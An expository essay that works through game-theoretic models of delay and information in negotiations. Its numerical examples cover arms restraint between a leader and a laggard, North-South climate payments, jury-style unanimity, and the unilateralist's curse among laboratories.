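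The bets may also be too large for anyone to honour. If each signal were right only 55% of the time, an alarmed party would think the other 50.5% likely to be alarmed, and a reassured party would think it 49.5% likely. For a liar to lose 10 on average, the mediator would have to pay out 495 or collect 505, although each party stands to lose only 100 from the danger itself. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof that the seller cannot extract everything if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability (a cap on what they can be made to pay). Dislike of risk therefore makes these bets harder to use, although it can make ordinary trade easier.

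Sovereign states can also refuse to pay after losing. An honest laggard that reported alarm would owe 25 whenever the leader was reassured, and would get no agreement in return. *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay 2008), a study of international crises, finds that correlated information does not remove the inefficiency if either side can walk out at any time, even after learning the terms. The fixed payment of 25 is less vulnerable to a walkout, because the laggard owes it only when both parties gain from signing.

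Correlation is more useful when there are many parties. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) studies neighbours who must all consent to a polluting plant, such as one that emits CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientific findings about CFCs would probably change everyone's opinion in the same direction. In the model, no party ever has to pay, and the mediator pays compensation only if every party claims high costs. A low-cost party thinks this very unlikely in a large group, so it has little reason to exaggerate. As the group grows, the outcome becomes efficient, the reverse of what Mailath and Postlewaite found for independent values. But the mediator must be able to make very large payments on rare occasions and needs to break even only on average. If the budget has to balance every time, Pesendorfer shows only that agreement remains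 possible in large groups.

A strategic lead that money cannot replace is a different kind of obstacle. Even if the leader placed no value on money, the payment of 25 would still deter a reassured laggard, because the laggard would have to pay it. An alarmed leader would still sign, since it gains 10 without the payment. But if losing its lead raised the leader's cost to 95, as in the earlier example of indivisible stakes, it would need compensation, and a government that fears military dependence on a rival may not accept any sum. The parties would then need another kind of concession, such as a matching limit on the laggard's forces. Delay or certified evidence might help show who was serious, but neither would make up for the lost lead.

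## Why do negotiators wait when waiting costs everyone?

When the leader and the laggard each name a price for restraint, they miss some deals that would help both. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a survey by Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), points out that this outcome is hard to sustain. In about 22% of cases in that example, the parties can tell from the two prices that a deal would still produce a gain, but the rules require them to walk away. Real negotiators can meet again next month. If they expect to, they have less reason to make a good offer now, so a deal they could have signed today comes late.

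Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies when negotiators have more time. Ausubel and colleagues explain that, if both parties discount the future at the same rate, signing a deal after it has lost half its value is equivalent to having a 50% chance of signing it today. A procedure that eventually reaches every worthwhile deal can therefore lose as much value as one that misses some of them.

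### Agreement without delay

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum. After each proposal, the other player accepts it or makes a counterproposal. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but both players prefer to settle sooner.

Suppose that the leader and the laggard both have alarming evidence and both know it, so an agreement gives them a joint gain of 70 to divide by means of a payment. Each round of talks reduces the value of any deal by 10%. Let v be the amount that a party keeps when it proposes. The other party could refuse and get v in the next round, which is worth 0.9v today, so it accepts 0.9v but nothing less. The two shares must add up to 70:

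v + 0.9v = 70

The proposer keeps about 36.8 and the other party gets 33.2. If the laggard proposes, it offers to pay the leader about 23.2, and the leader signs at once. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the payment approaches 25, which gives each party 35.

The option to wait determines the terms, but neither party waits, because they would only reach a similar bargain later with less to divide. Differences in patience also affect the terms. In a version of the model where each round reduces each player's payoff by a fixed amount, Rubinstein finds that a first proposer who loses less per round gets everything, however small the difference. A party would therefore gain a lot by appearing more patient than it is.

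A bargaining game can have several equilibria even when the players have full information. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, show that this can happen when the players also take actions that affect each other while they disagree, as two laboratories racing to build the same system would. Ausubel and colleagues mention multiple equilibria as an alternative to hidden information in explaining costly disputes.

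### How waiting reveals a weak interest in a deal

Now return to the case where only the leader knows whether restraint would cost it 80 or 130. If the laggard knew too, and they split the joint gain evenly, the terms would be:

| Leader's cost | Joint gain | Payment to the leader | Gain to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 25 | 35 |
| 130 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

A low-cost leader would gain 60 instead of 35 if the laggard believed its cost was high, so the laggard will not believe a leader that merely claims a high cost.

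The leader can make its claim of high costs believable by waiting. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value each year, and the laggard pays 50 only to a leader that has held out for about 5.1 years. A low-cost leader would gain 60 from that deal, but the delay reduces the gain to 35, which it could also get by accepting 25 immediately. A high-cost leader would lose 15 by accepting 25, so it waits. By the time it signs, the gain of 10 to each party has shrunk to 5.8.

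Waiting works as a signal here because a party with more to gain from the deal loses more by waiting. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) found equilibria in which negotiators use delay to show the strength of their position, and this delay persists even when they can exchange offers quickly. In the example, a low-cost leader would imitate a high-cost one unless the wait was about five years, even if the delegations could meet every day.

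*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extends the idea to a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a deal is worth to them. At first neither makes an offer. As time passes, each comes to believe the other has less to gain, because a party with a lot to gain would have made an offer by now. Eventually the less patient one makes an offer, and its timing reveals what the deal is worth to that party. The other either accepts or waits longer and makes a counter-offer, which the first accepts. They reach every deal that would benefit both, but only after a delay. The paper opens with a newspaper report from Korea in 1969, where an American and a North Korean general sat in silence for four and a half hours while the American waited for the other to propose a recess.

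Cramton explains that waiting is a more credible signal than demanding a high price, because a seller who is eager for a deal can imitate a high demand more easily than a long silence. He also warns that his equilibrium is one of infinitely many, so his model shows only how rational negotiators might behave. Fearon cites Kennan and Wilson's *Bargaining with Private Information* (1991) to support the general point that uncertainty about what an agreement is worth to the other side can cause wasteful delay.

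Uncertainty about each other's patience is, in principle, less of an obstacle to agreement than uncertainty about each other's stakes. Ausubel and colleagues note that if the parties know each other's gains from a deal but not how patient each is, a price between their known valuations allows an efficient agreement. With a cost of 80, for example, a payment of 25 leaves both the leader and the laggard better off, however impatient they are. They may still delay if each tries to look patient in the hope of better terms.

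### When should delay disappear?

According to the Coase conjecture, delay vanishes as the time between offers shrinks, even when one side has private information. Suppose the laggard now makes all the offers. A high-cost leader needs at least 40, but the laggard would like to pay a low-cost leader less, so it might start with a lower offer and raise it to 40 if the leader refuses.

A low-cost leader can anticipate this. It gains 50 from a payment of 40. If the next offer is a year away, waiting would reduce that gain to 45, so the leader accepts 35 now. It holds out for about 39.6 if the next offer is a month away, and for 39.99 if it is a day away. The laggard might still try a lower offer or two, but doing so would save it almost nothing and delay the deal by only a few days.

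According to Fearon, the Coase conjecture holds under fairly restrictive conditions. One side must make all the offers, only the other side may have private information, and both must know that some deal would benefit them. Cramton describes results by Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson that also require the informed party to follow a stationary strategy, meaning that its response to an offer does not depend on how the talks have gone.

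Rapid offers rule out the five-year silence only if the laggard can keep improving its own offer while the leader says nothing. Cramton, like Admati and Perry, assumes that it cannot. Cramton argues that raising an unanswered offer makes a party look weak and encourages the other to hold out for more. This seems plausible for governments, which often have to defend a concession at home, but a government that badly wanted a deal might accept looking weak.

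When both sides have private information, delays can get longer as waiting does them less harm. Fearon explains that a tough party must then wait longer to prove that it is tough. He also cites a model by Abreu and Gul in which each side is unsure of the other's bargaining strategy. As offers become more frequent in this model, bargaining becomes a contest over who can wait longer, almost regardless of who makes the offers.

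Delay can also persist when a leader negotiates through an expert. In Kosterina's *Delegated Bargaining* (2021), a diplomat knows what an agreement would cost and the president does not. A foreign government makes all the offers, and the president decides each time whether to send the diplomat or negotiate in person. If the foreign government thinks the president may soon take over and accept a deal without knowing its cost, it has less reason to improve its offer to the diplomat. The president cannot prevent this by promising to always send the diplomat, because she could break the promise later.

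Kosterina illustrates the model with the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. The talks made little progress while the preferences of Iran's negotiators were close to those of the Supreme Leader, but produced a deal in 2015 after a new president appointed a team that was more eager to agree. This sequence fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the new government wanted an agreement more than the old one had.

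In most of these models, a party has private information about its own stake in the deal. Vincent (1989), in *Bargaining With Common Values*, finds that long delays are also typical when the two sides' valuations are correlated, as they would be if both depended on the same danger.

### Refusal as a signal in climate talks

Caparrós, Péreau and Tazdaït (2004), in *North-South Climate Change Negotiations*, apply this reasoning to talks in which industrialised countries (the North) pay developing countries (the South) to limit their emissions. The model treats each group as one party. Researchers have studied the North's costs in detail, but statistics on the South's costs are scarce, so only the South knows the smallest payment it would accept.

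Suppose that the South's restraint is worth 100 to the North, that the South needs either 20 or 60 to agree, and that each round of talks reduces the value of a deal by 10%. If the North knew what the South needed, it would open with about 58 for a South that needs 20 or 79 for one that needs 60, and the South would accept. When the North doesn't know, a South that needs only 20 refuses 58, because it could pretend to need 60 and get 81 in the next round, though it will settle for 75 now.

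The North therefore chooses between two opening offers:

| North's first offer | North's gain if the South needs 20 | North's gain if the South needs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 17, after a refusal and a counter-offer of 81 |
| 79 | 21 | 21 |

If the North thinks that the South is more likely to need 20 than 60, it offers 75 and learns from a refusal that the South needs 60. Otherwise it offers 79, which the South accepts in either case, so the North never learns which amount the South needed. A South that needs only 20 gains about 17 from secrecy even when it accepts 75. A South that needs 60 does equally well with either opening offer, so in this example the whole loss from delay falls on the North.

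In this model, the talks never last more than two rounds because there are only two types. Caparrós and colleagues acknowledge that the talks would take longer with more types. Even so, governments have negotiated over climate change for decades, and it is hard to believe that they spent most of that time learning each other's minimum payments.

The same model suggests why groups within the South might negotiate separately. If a treaty needs both of two groups, each can demand more by threatening to hold it up. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States withdrew, this rule gave Russia and some others a lot of bargaining power. If either group alone were enough for the North, the two groups would do better to negotiate together, so that the North could not play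 one off against the other.

### Deadlines

In *Bargaining over a climate deal*, Courtois and Tazdaït (2011) consider a similar negotiation with a deadline, in which the North offers to pay the South to stop cutting down its forests. The North makes one offer now and, if the South refuses, a final one later. Deforestation between the two rounds does permanent damage, and the South expects compensation for that too.

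Suppose again that the South's restraint is worth 100 to the North and that the South needs either 20 or 60 to agree. An offer of 60 secures an agreement at once and leaves the North with 40. An offer of 20 would leave the North with 80, but the South could accept it only if it needs just 20. If the North thinks the South is more likely to need 60, it offers 60 immediately, however patient it is and however much damage delay would cause.

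If the North thinks there is only a 30% chance that the South needs 60, it may risk making an offer that such a South would refuse. Suppose each side loses 5 to damage between rounds, and a deal in the second round is worth only 40% as much as the same deal today. The North then opens with 36. A South that needs 20 accepts, because waiting for the second-round offer would be worth no more to it. A South that needs 60 refuses and gets 65 in the second round, including 5 to compensate for the damage.

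If delay reduces the value of a deal by only 10%, the cheaper type would refuse anything below 56 if it expected the higher offer later. The North does better by offering only the minimum, 20 in the first round and 25 in the second. A South that needs 60 refuses both offers and the negotiations fail, even though an agreement would have benefited both sides. The cheaper type also sometimes refuses the first offer. If it always accepted, the North would know after a refusal that the South needed 60, and would raise its offer.

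A deadline has these effects only if the parties believe it. Fearon writes that self-imposed deadlines in world trade talks did little to draw out final offers. The main concessions in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s came just before the American government's legal authority to negotiate expired, and it had not asked Congress for an extension. Later, in the Uruguay Round dispute over farm subsidies, the United States and the European Community let even legal deadlines like this pass while each waited for the other to back down.

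### Holding out for better terms

A war of attrition is a contest in which waiting harms both sides, but each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. Fearon's 1998 model has two possible agreements. Both states prefer either agreement to none, but each favours a different one, and they cannot compromise between the two. The first state to concede accepts the agreement the other favours.

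Suppose that waiting costs each side 2 a month and that a side's preferred terms are worth 24 more to it than the other side's. If one side were certain to give up soon, the other would wait. If it were certain never to give up, the other would concede at once. In the equilibrium with delay, each side is unsure when the other will concede, and its chance of winning in the next month just makes up for the cost of waiting:

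monthly chance that the other side concedes × 24 = 2

Each side therefore concedes at a rate of 1/12 a month. Together they end the contest at a rate of 1/6 a month, so the expected delay is six months, with about a 14% chance of more than a year. Each side expects to lose 6 × 2 = 12 by waiting, and its even chance of winning terms worth 24 more gives it an expected gain of 12. Each side therefore does no better on average than if it had conceded on the first day.

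In this version, each side knows everything except the other's next move. Delay arises because the parties must choose between two fixed options, whereas in Rubinstein's game they could compromise. Fearon admits that this is probably the most restrictive assumption in his model, since states can usually offer a compromise in principle. He suggests that new offers may be hard to make in practice because ministries and interest groups at home must first agree on them. The model also has equilibria in which one side concedes immediately, so having only two options does not always lead to a long contest.

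Oddly, the model implies that the side that loses more from waiting is more likely to win. If the laggard loses 4 a month and the leader still loses 2, the leader must concede at a rate of 4/24 a month to keep the laggard indifferent between waiting and conceding, while the laggard concedes at a rate of only 2/24. The laggard therefore wins two-thirds of the time.

This oddity disappears in another version of Fearon's model, where each state knows its own cost of going without an agreement but not the other's. Costs lie between 1 and 2, and the prize is a stream of benefits worth 1 a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a state with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about four years and a state with a cost of 1.1 for about 17. The state with the lower cost therefore wins, and its continued waiting shows the other that its cost is low.

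### Why a longer future can delay a deal

Scholars of international cooperation had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon agrees that this helps them enforce an agreement. But the terms then matter for longer, which gives each state more reason to hold out for the terms it prefers.

Suppose the better terms are worth an extra 1 a month, and each side loses 2 for every month without an agreement. If the parties expect an agreement to last about two years, the better terms are worth 24 in total and the expected delay is six months. If they expect it to last ten years, the better terms are worth 120 and the expected delay is 30 months.

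The longer agreement is also easier to enforce. A party whose cheating ended the agreement would lose about 48 under a two-year agreement, or 240 under a ten-year one. If it could gain 100 by cheating before anyone noticed, only the ten-year agreement would deter it.

If states expect cheating to ruin any agreement, they have little reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Fearon points out that this can mislead researchers who study only serious negotiations. They will mostly see arguments about who should concede, because the cases where enforcement looked hopeless never reached that stage.

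Fearon's main historical case is the arms race in the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that American leaders saw the race as costly but expected better terms if they held out. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. The memo supports Fearon's account of what Dulles was waiting for, but it cannot show that an agreement acceptable to both governments already existed.

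Fearon observes that governments often agree quickly on short-lived matters, such as joint action to stabilise a currency, while disputes over territory can last for decades. He treats this as only a rough test, because how much leaders care about the future is hard to measure and territorial disputes differ from currency crises in many other ways.

A state may have less reason to hold out when many states are negotiating, because the others could go ahead without it. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area. The threat to go ahead without a state is weaker when the treaty needs that state's signature.

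### When the most worried countries hide their concern

Countries may also wait for others to do the work. In a 1996 model by the economist Mehmet Bac, countries have private information about how much they value a shared environmental resource, and those that value it most have a reason to hide how much they care.

A country may be tempted to wait in case another removes the danger first. Suppose either of two countries could remove it alone at a cost of 50. A worried country values the protection at 90, while an unworried one values it at 30 and will never act. A worried country gains 40 if it acts now and 90 if the other acts. If a year's delay reduces these gains by 10%, it does better to wait a year, and then act itself if necessary, when the chance that the other will act in the meantime is more than about 9%.

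Countries delay because each can free ride if the other pays for protection. Neither knows how worried the other is, so each can hope that the other will act first. A country known to be worried would have little hope of this, because the other could wait for it to act. Each worried country therefore has a reason to behave like an unworried one. The longer neither acts, the more likely it seems to each that the other does not care, until one gives up waiting and pays for the protection itself.

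Uncertainty about patience can also make countries more generous. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2018) models talks like those that produced the 2015 Paris climate agreement, in which each country proposes its own contribution. All must accept the full set of pledges or start again after a delay. If every country knew how much delay the others would tolerate, each could lower its pledge slightly without provoking a refusal, and they would end up promising only what they would have done anyway. When that tolerance is uncertain, a smaller pledge might be refused, so each country offers more. But in Harstad's model the uncertainty comes from passing political pressures, and countries don't know even their own tolerance until after the pledges are made, so none has private information about it when pledging.

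### If the danger grows during the talks

A growing danger raises the cost of waiting, which shortens the expected delay in the war of attrition. If waiting cost each side 4 a month instead of 2, each would concede at a rate of 1/6 a month, and the expected delay would fall from six months to three. But each side would still expect to lose 12 by waiting, as before. The parties lose less only if the higher cost leads one of them to concede at the start or to look for a compromise.

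Growing damage can also stop delay from working as a signal. In the earlier example, a five-year wait separates the two types of leader because it removes the same percentage of each one's gain, and the low-cost leader's gain is larger. Suppose instead that delay reduces the value of protection by the same amount for everyone, while the costs of restraint stay the same. A low-cost leader would need to lose at least 25 before it stopped pretending to have high costs. But when restraint costs the leader 130, the joint gain is only 20, so no deal is possible once each party has lost 10, which is too soon for the high-cost leader to prove its claim by waiting.

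Courtois and Tazdaït conclude that the faster an agreement loses value, the more the North will offer at the start. In the example with a 30% chance that the South needs 60, this holds when the loss comes from impatience but not when it comes from damage. Suppose that a second-round deal is again worth only 40% as much as the same deal today. If the damage to each side is 5, the North opens with 36 and, in the second round, pays enough for a South that needs 60 to sign. If the damage to each side is 15, paying that much later would leave the North with only 10 before discounting. The North therefore offers the minimum in both rounds, as their threshold formula also predicts, and a South that needs 60 never signs.

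## What changes when the hidden fact is the danger itself?

In most of the bargaining models so far, a party that held out revealed something about its own stake in the deal. The size of the danger is a common value, so when a party has private evidence about it, its decision to sign or refuse also reveals something about the risk to everyone else. Signing suggests that the evidence is alarming, and refusing suggests that it is not.

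Suppose that the burden of restraint is 80 for the leader and 55 for the laggard, and that they never discuss their evidence. An alarmed leader would refuse to sign if it considered only its own evidence. But its signature has no effect unless the laggard also signs, and a laggard with this burden signs only when it is alarmed. The alarmed leader should therefore decide as if both parties had alarming evidence. It then signs, and the parties reach an efficient agreement without sharing their evidence.

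If the laggard's burden is only 30, a reassured laggard would sign too, so the leader learns no more from the laggard's signature than from what it says. The leader learns more from an offer to pay it 25, because only an alarmed laggard would gain from making that offer.

### When every party must sign

With more parties, each signatory can infer more from the others' consent. Suppose five parties each lose 55 from restraint, and the agreement needs all five. If the other four sign only when alarmed, a reassured party's signature matters only when all four have seen alarming signals. Even counting the party's own reassuring signal, the probability of danger is then 0.96, so it should sign despite its own evidence.

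The others can reason in the same way, and once reassured parties sign, each signature is weaker evidence of alarm. Let s be the chance that a reassured party signs. In equilibrium, such a party is indifferent, so the odds of danger, given its own evidence and four other signatures, must equal the odds at which restraint is just worth its cost:

(1/3) × [(0.75 + 0.25s) / (0.25 + 0.75s)]⁴ = 0.55 / 0.45

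This gives s of about 0.51. The table compares the results with those of a majority vote that binds everyone. In that vote, each party does best by following its own evidence.

| Number of parties | Unanimity: agreement if danger is High | Unanimity: agreement if danger is Low | Majority: agreement if danger is High | Majority: agreement if danger is Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 7% | 84% | 16% |
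| 5 | 52% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 21 | 52% | 13% | 99% | 1% |

Unanimity is a weaker safeguard against needless agreements than it looks. If five parties each signed only when alarmed, they would restrain themselves needlessly 0.1% of the time. When they take account of each other's consent, they do so 10% of the time, and they still miss almost half of the agreements they need.

In a model of juries, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998, *Convicting the Innocent*) found that requiring a unanimous vote to convict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. They also found that a larger jury may be more likely than a smaller one to convict an innocent defendant.

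Discussion can solve the problem when the parties want the same thing. Five parties with equal burdens could compare their evidence and all sign if at least three were alarmed, giving the same result as the majority vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that, under certain general conditions, jurors can do no better than vote sincerely if they can communicate or if a split jury leads to a mistrial. Unanimity then performs better than any other rule. However, jurors in these models have much more similar aims than governments with unequal burdens. Feddersen told Chen, in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

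People seem to draw inferences from others' votes. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a similar decision. Under a unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. The model explained individual votes well but group decisions less well, so the table's percentages are best read as showing the direction of the effect.

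### When one party can act for everyone

The opposite problem arises when any party can act without the others' consent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider several agents who care only about the common good and can each undertake an initiative that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, they will undertake the initiative more often than they should, because one agent who is too optimistic can go ahead alone.

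Suppose that any of five laboratories could start a project that would bring each of them a benefit of 40, but also a loss of 100 if the danger is High. Unlike the competitors in models of an AI race, they gain nothing by going first. A reassured laboratory puts the probability of High danger at 0.25 and expects a gain of 15, so it starts the project. When the danger is High, a single laboratory would be wrongly reassured 25% of the time. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one is wrongly reassured and starts the project is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

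*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the related winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the object was worth less. A laboratory can correct for this by asking when its decision would matter. If the others start the project whenever they are reassured, its choice matters only when all four are alarmed. The danger is then 0.96, and going ahead would lose 56 on average.

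If all five laboratories reason like this, each laboratory with reassuring evidence goes ahead only about 29% of the time. The chance that they start a harmful project falls to 32%, but the chance that they start a harmless one also falls, from almost 100% to 71%. If they pooled their evidence, they would start a harmful project only 10% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time.

The published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that would discourage agents from acting alone. Schubert (2022) lists ways to put this into practice, such as deciding as a group, deliberating before acting or deferring to the other members. His examples of the problem include leaks about weapons technology and the possibility that one country uses geoengineering to limit climate change.

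The risk of excessive optimism doesn't show that deference works better in practice. A critical forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that the 2016 article acknowledges the historical record does not clearly support its principle. A group may also be too cautious, or its members may share a mistaken belief that goes untested unless someone acts alone.

Requiring every party's consent to a treaty does not protect against the unilateralist's curse if the treaty is meant to stop a dangerous project. The party least worried about the danger is the most likely to refuse to sign, and also the most likely to start the project without a treaty. Requiring every party's consent to the project itself would protect against the curse.

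### Delay that rapid offers cannot remove

A party may also know something that determines both how dangerous its work is to others and how much it would lose by stopping. Suppose a laboratory has built a system that is equally likely to be powerful or weak, and only the laboratory knows which. A rival offers to pay it to shelve the system:

| System | Worth to the laboratory | Benefit to the rival if the laboratory shelves it | Joint gain |
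|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Weak | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An agreement is worthwhile whether the system is weak or powerful. A payment of 60 would persuade the laboratory to shelve either kind, but shelving the system is worth only 50 to the rival on average. The rival will offer 60 only once it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the system is powerful. It can become that confident only if a laboratory with a weak system sometimes accepts a lower offer first, so that a refusal is evidence of a powerful one.

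The rival has no reason to pay more than 20 for an agreement that it expects only a laboratory with a weak system to accept. That laboratory will take 20 only if waiting for 60 is no better. If a deal loses 10% of its value each year, the wait for 60 must be at least 10.4 years. More frequent offers cannot reduce this minimum, because the laboratory would hold out for 60 if the wait were any shorter.

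*Bargaining with Interdependent Values* (Deneckere and Liang, 2006) shows that when the hidden fact affects both sides, delay can survive rapid offers, contrary to the Coase conjecture. In the paper's model, a seller knows what determines an object's value to both players, and an uninformed buyer makes all the offers. If an efficient agreement would be possible in a single round, delay disappears as offers become more frequent. In the example, this would happen if the system were 75% likely to be powerful, because the rival's average benefit would then be 65 and it could offer 60 at once.

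When an efficient agreement is not possible in a single round, Deneckere and Liang find that agreement is likely only in short bursts, separated by long periods when it almost never happens. The result may even be worse than if the buyer could make only one offer. In the example, if the rival offers 60 as soon as it can without a loss, the parties agree early 25% of the time and otherwise take at least 10.4 years. Their average joint gain is at most 10 out of a possible 20. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer of slightly more than zero would also produce about 10, because only a laboratory with a weak system would accept it.

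The problem arises here because the system the rival most wants shelved is also the one the laboratory least wants to give up. If the laboratory had instead found evidence that its system threatened everyone, including itself, it would accept a smaller payment for an agreement worth more to the rival.

### Choosing between two plans

So far the parties have been deciding whether to act. They may instead agree that they need a treaty but disagree about which one. In Damiano, Li and Suen's model of two parties with rival plans, delay can help them choose.

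There are three possible states of the world. The leader's plan may be better for both parties, the laggard's plan may be better for both, or each party may be better off with its own plan. Suppose that a party gets 100 from the better plan for it and 60 from the other. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the laggard's:

| Plan chosen | Leader's plan better for both | Conflict | Laggard's plan better for both |
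|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's | 100, 100 | 100, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Laggard's | 60, 60 | 60, 100 | 100, 100 |

A party is informed if it knows that its own plan is better for both. An uninformed party can't tell whether the other's plan is better for both or their interests conflict. Let π be the probability that the leader's plan is better for both, which is also the probability that the laggard's is. Conflict then has probability 1 − 2π. An uninformed party has ruled out one of the states in which they agree, so it puts the chance of conflict at

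γ = (1 − 2π) / (1 − π)

Damiano and colleagues call γ the degree of conflict. If the parties vote once and toss a coin when they disagree, an uninformed party can insist on its own plan or concede. Insisting leaves it 20 better off than conceding if there is a conflict, and 20 worse off if the other party's plan is better for both.

If π is 0.4, γ is 0.2/0.6, or one third. An uninformed party would lose 6.7 on average by insisting, so it concedes. The parties always choose the plan that is better for both when there is one, and toss a coin only when their interests conflict.

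If π is 0.25, γ is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and a party gains 6.7 by insisting. Both parties then insist regardless of what they know, so the outcome always depends on the coin. Each gets 80 on average, but would get 90 if both shared what they know.

A short calculation shows why no other rule for an immediate decision would help. Suppose that a rule chose the laggard's plan more often, by an amount d, when it was better for both than when the leader's was. Honest reporting by uninformed parties would require

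(1 − γ) × d ≥ γ × d

If γ is above one half, this holds only when d is zero, so the rule would have to ignore the parties' reports. When π is 0.25, requiring a party that insists to pay the other between 6.7 and 20 would solve the problem, but negotiators may not be able to buy and sell support for a safety plan.

### How costly votes bring out information

Now suppose that the parties vote repeatedly until they agree, and that each disagreement costs both of them 10. An informed party always insists. An uninformed party sometimes concedes, and is more likely to do so after each round in which both have insisted. When π is 0.25, the equilibrium is as follows:

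| Round | Uninformed party's estimate of the chance of conflict | Chance that it insists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 59% | 68% |
| 3 | 49% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 7% | 0% |

The estimate falls because an informed opponent always insists and an uninformed one does not. After the first round, Bayes' rule gives

(0.67 × 0.71) / (0.67 × 0.71 + 0.33) = 0.59

By the sixth round, an uninformed party is sure enough that the other is informed to concede outright. If one plan is better for both, they therefore choose it within six rounds. If both concede in the same round, they learn that their interests conflict. The information is then fully shared, but the dispute continues as a contest of endurance in which each party insists 81% of the time.

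The harm from delay makes the parties reveal what they know, because an uninformed party is more likely to face disagreement, and so delay, if it insists than if it concedes. If each round did less harm, the parties would insist more often and the talks would take more rounds. Damiano and colleagues show that delay can leave the parties better off on average than an immediate coin toss, even when each round does very little harm.

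But this holds only for moderate conflict. When π is 0.25 and each round lowers payoffs by 10, the parties get only 74 on average, compared with 80 from the coin. Under Damiano and colleagues' formulas for very small reductions per round, repeated voting beats the coin only when γ is between 0.50 and about 0.56, or π between about 0.30 and 0.33. In that range, the parties would waste their information without repeated voting, but an uninformed party needs little persuading to concede.

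### What a deadline changes

*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) models parties who can concede at any moment. If they still disagree at the deadline, a coin toss decides the outcome. Suppose each party loses 2 a month by waiting and π is 0.31, so γ is about 0.55. The best deadline is then about seven months away. Uninformed parties concede gradually for the first two months, nobody concedes for the next five, and every remaining uninformed party concedes at the deadline.

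An uninformed party has a reason to stay silent for the five months. If there is a conflict, it gets 60 by conceding now, but an average of 80 from the coin toss if both parties concede at the deadline. By this point it thinks conflict is 50% likely, so its expected gain from waiting is 10, which equals what it loses from five months of delay.

With a deadline less than about a month away, both parties would insist until the end and the coin would decide. With a deadline more than seven months away, they would still choose the right plan but would take longer. The 2011 paper calls it stalling when the parties stop conceding and then concede at the deadline, and deadlock when they never concede again. Extending a deadline that already allows some gradual concessions makes the parties worse off on average if they are stalling, but helps if they are heading for deadlock. A mediator who sees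 only that concessions have stopped might find it hard to tell which is happening.

A threatened suspension of talks can work much better than a deadline. The parties hold one vote, and if both insist, they suspend talks for a fixed time and then toss a coin. When π is 0.25, uninformed parties concede immediately if a suspension would make each party lose at least 20, so the suspension never happens. With a deadline, the parties wait before the decisive concession, so they lose from the delay even when they agree.

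Damiano, Li and Suen (2012), in *Optimal Delay in Committees*, point out two weaknesses of such a threat. A mistake by one party would hurt both, and once talks had failed, both would want to resume them early. As γ approaches 1, the suspension needed also grows without limit. The next table compares the average payoff to each party under these procedures, assuming that they could commit to a suspension costing at most 10:

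| Procedure | π = 0.25 | π = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, then a coin toss | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Repeated votes at very small cost, no deadline | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Gradual concessions with the shortest deadline that ensures the right plan | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| One vote with a threatened suspension | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Full sharing of information | 90.0 | 92.4 |

The parties may do better with several votes if the longest suspension they can commit to is too short to make uninformed parties concede at once. *Optimal Delay in Committees* finds that the best schedule alternates between the longest possible suspension and shorter ones. Uninformed parties concede as much as they can in one round and nothing in the next. A round without concessions makes failure in the round before it worse, so the parties try harder to avoid that failure. When the degree of conflict is very high, an immediate coin toss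 is still best. In the published version, Damiano, Li and Suen (2021) find the same alternation when delay reduces the value of an agreement by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

### Is delay still useful if the danger grows?

These examples use a constant cost of waiting, but in talks about a growing danger, that cost may rise each month. Suppose that π is 0.31 and each party's monthly cost starts at 2 and doubles every six months. In the model with gradual concessions, an uninformed party's estimate depends on how much the parties have lost by waiting, not on how quickly they lost it. The best deadline therefore moves from about seven months to about five, but the most each party can lose by waiting stays at about 14.

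As in the war of attrition, a growing danger would speed up the talks without making the parties themselves worse off. An interim pause that halved the monthly cost would slow the talks down, because the parties would have more time and would use all of it.

This result assumes that delay harms only the parties. When π is 0.31, the best deadline leads to better choices of plan than the coin toss, worth an average of 12.4 to each party, but each party loses 11.3 from waiting, so the net gain is 1.1. If the delay also harms people outside the talks, it does more harm than good once their losses exceed about a tenth of the parties' losses from waiting. Outsiders could easily lose more than that when the danger threatens whole populations.

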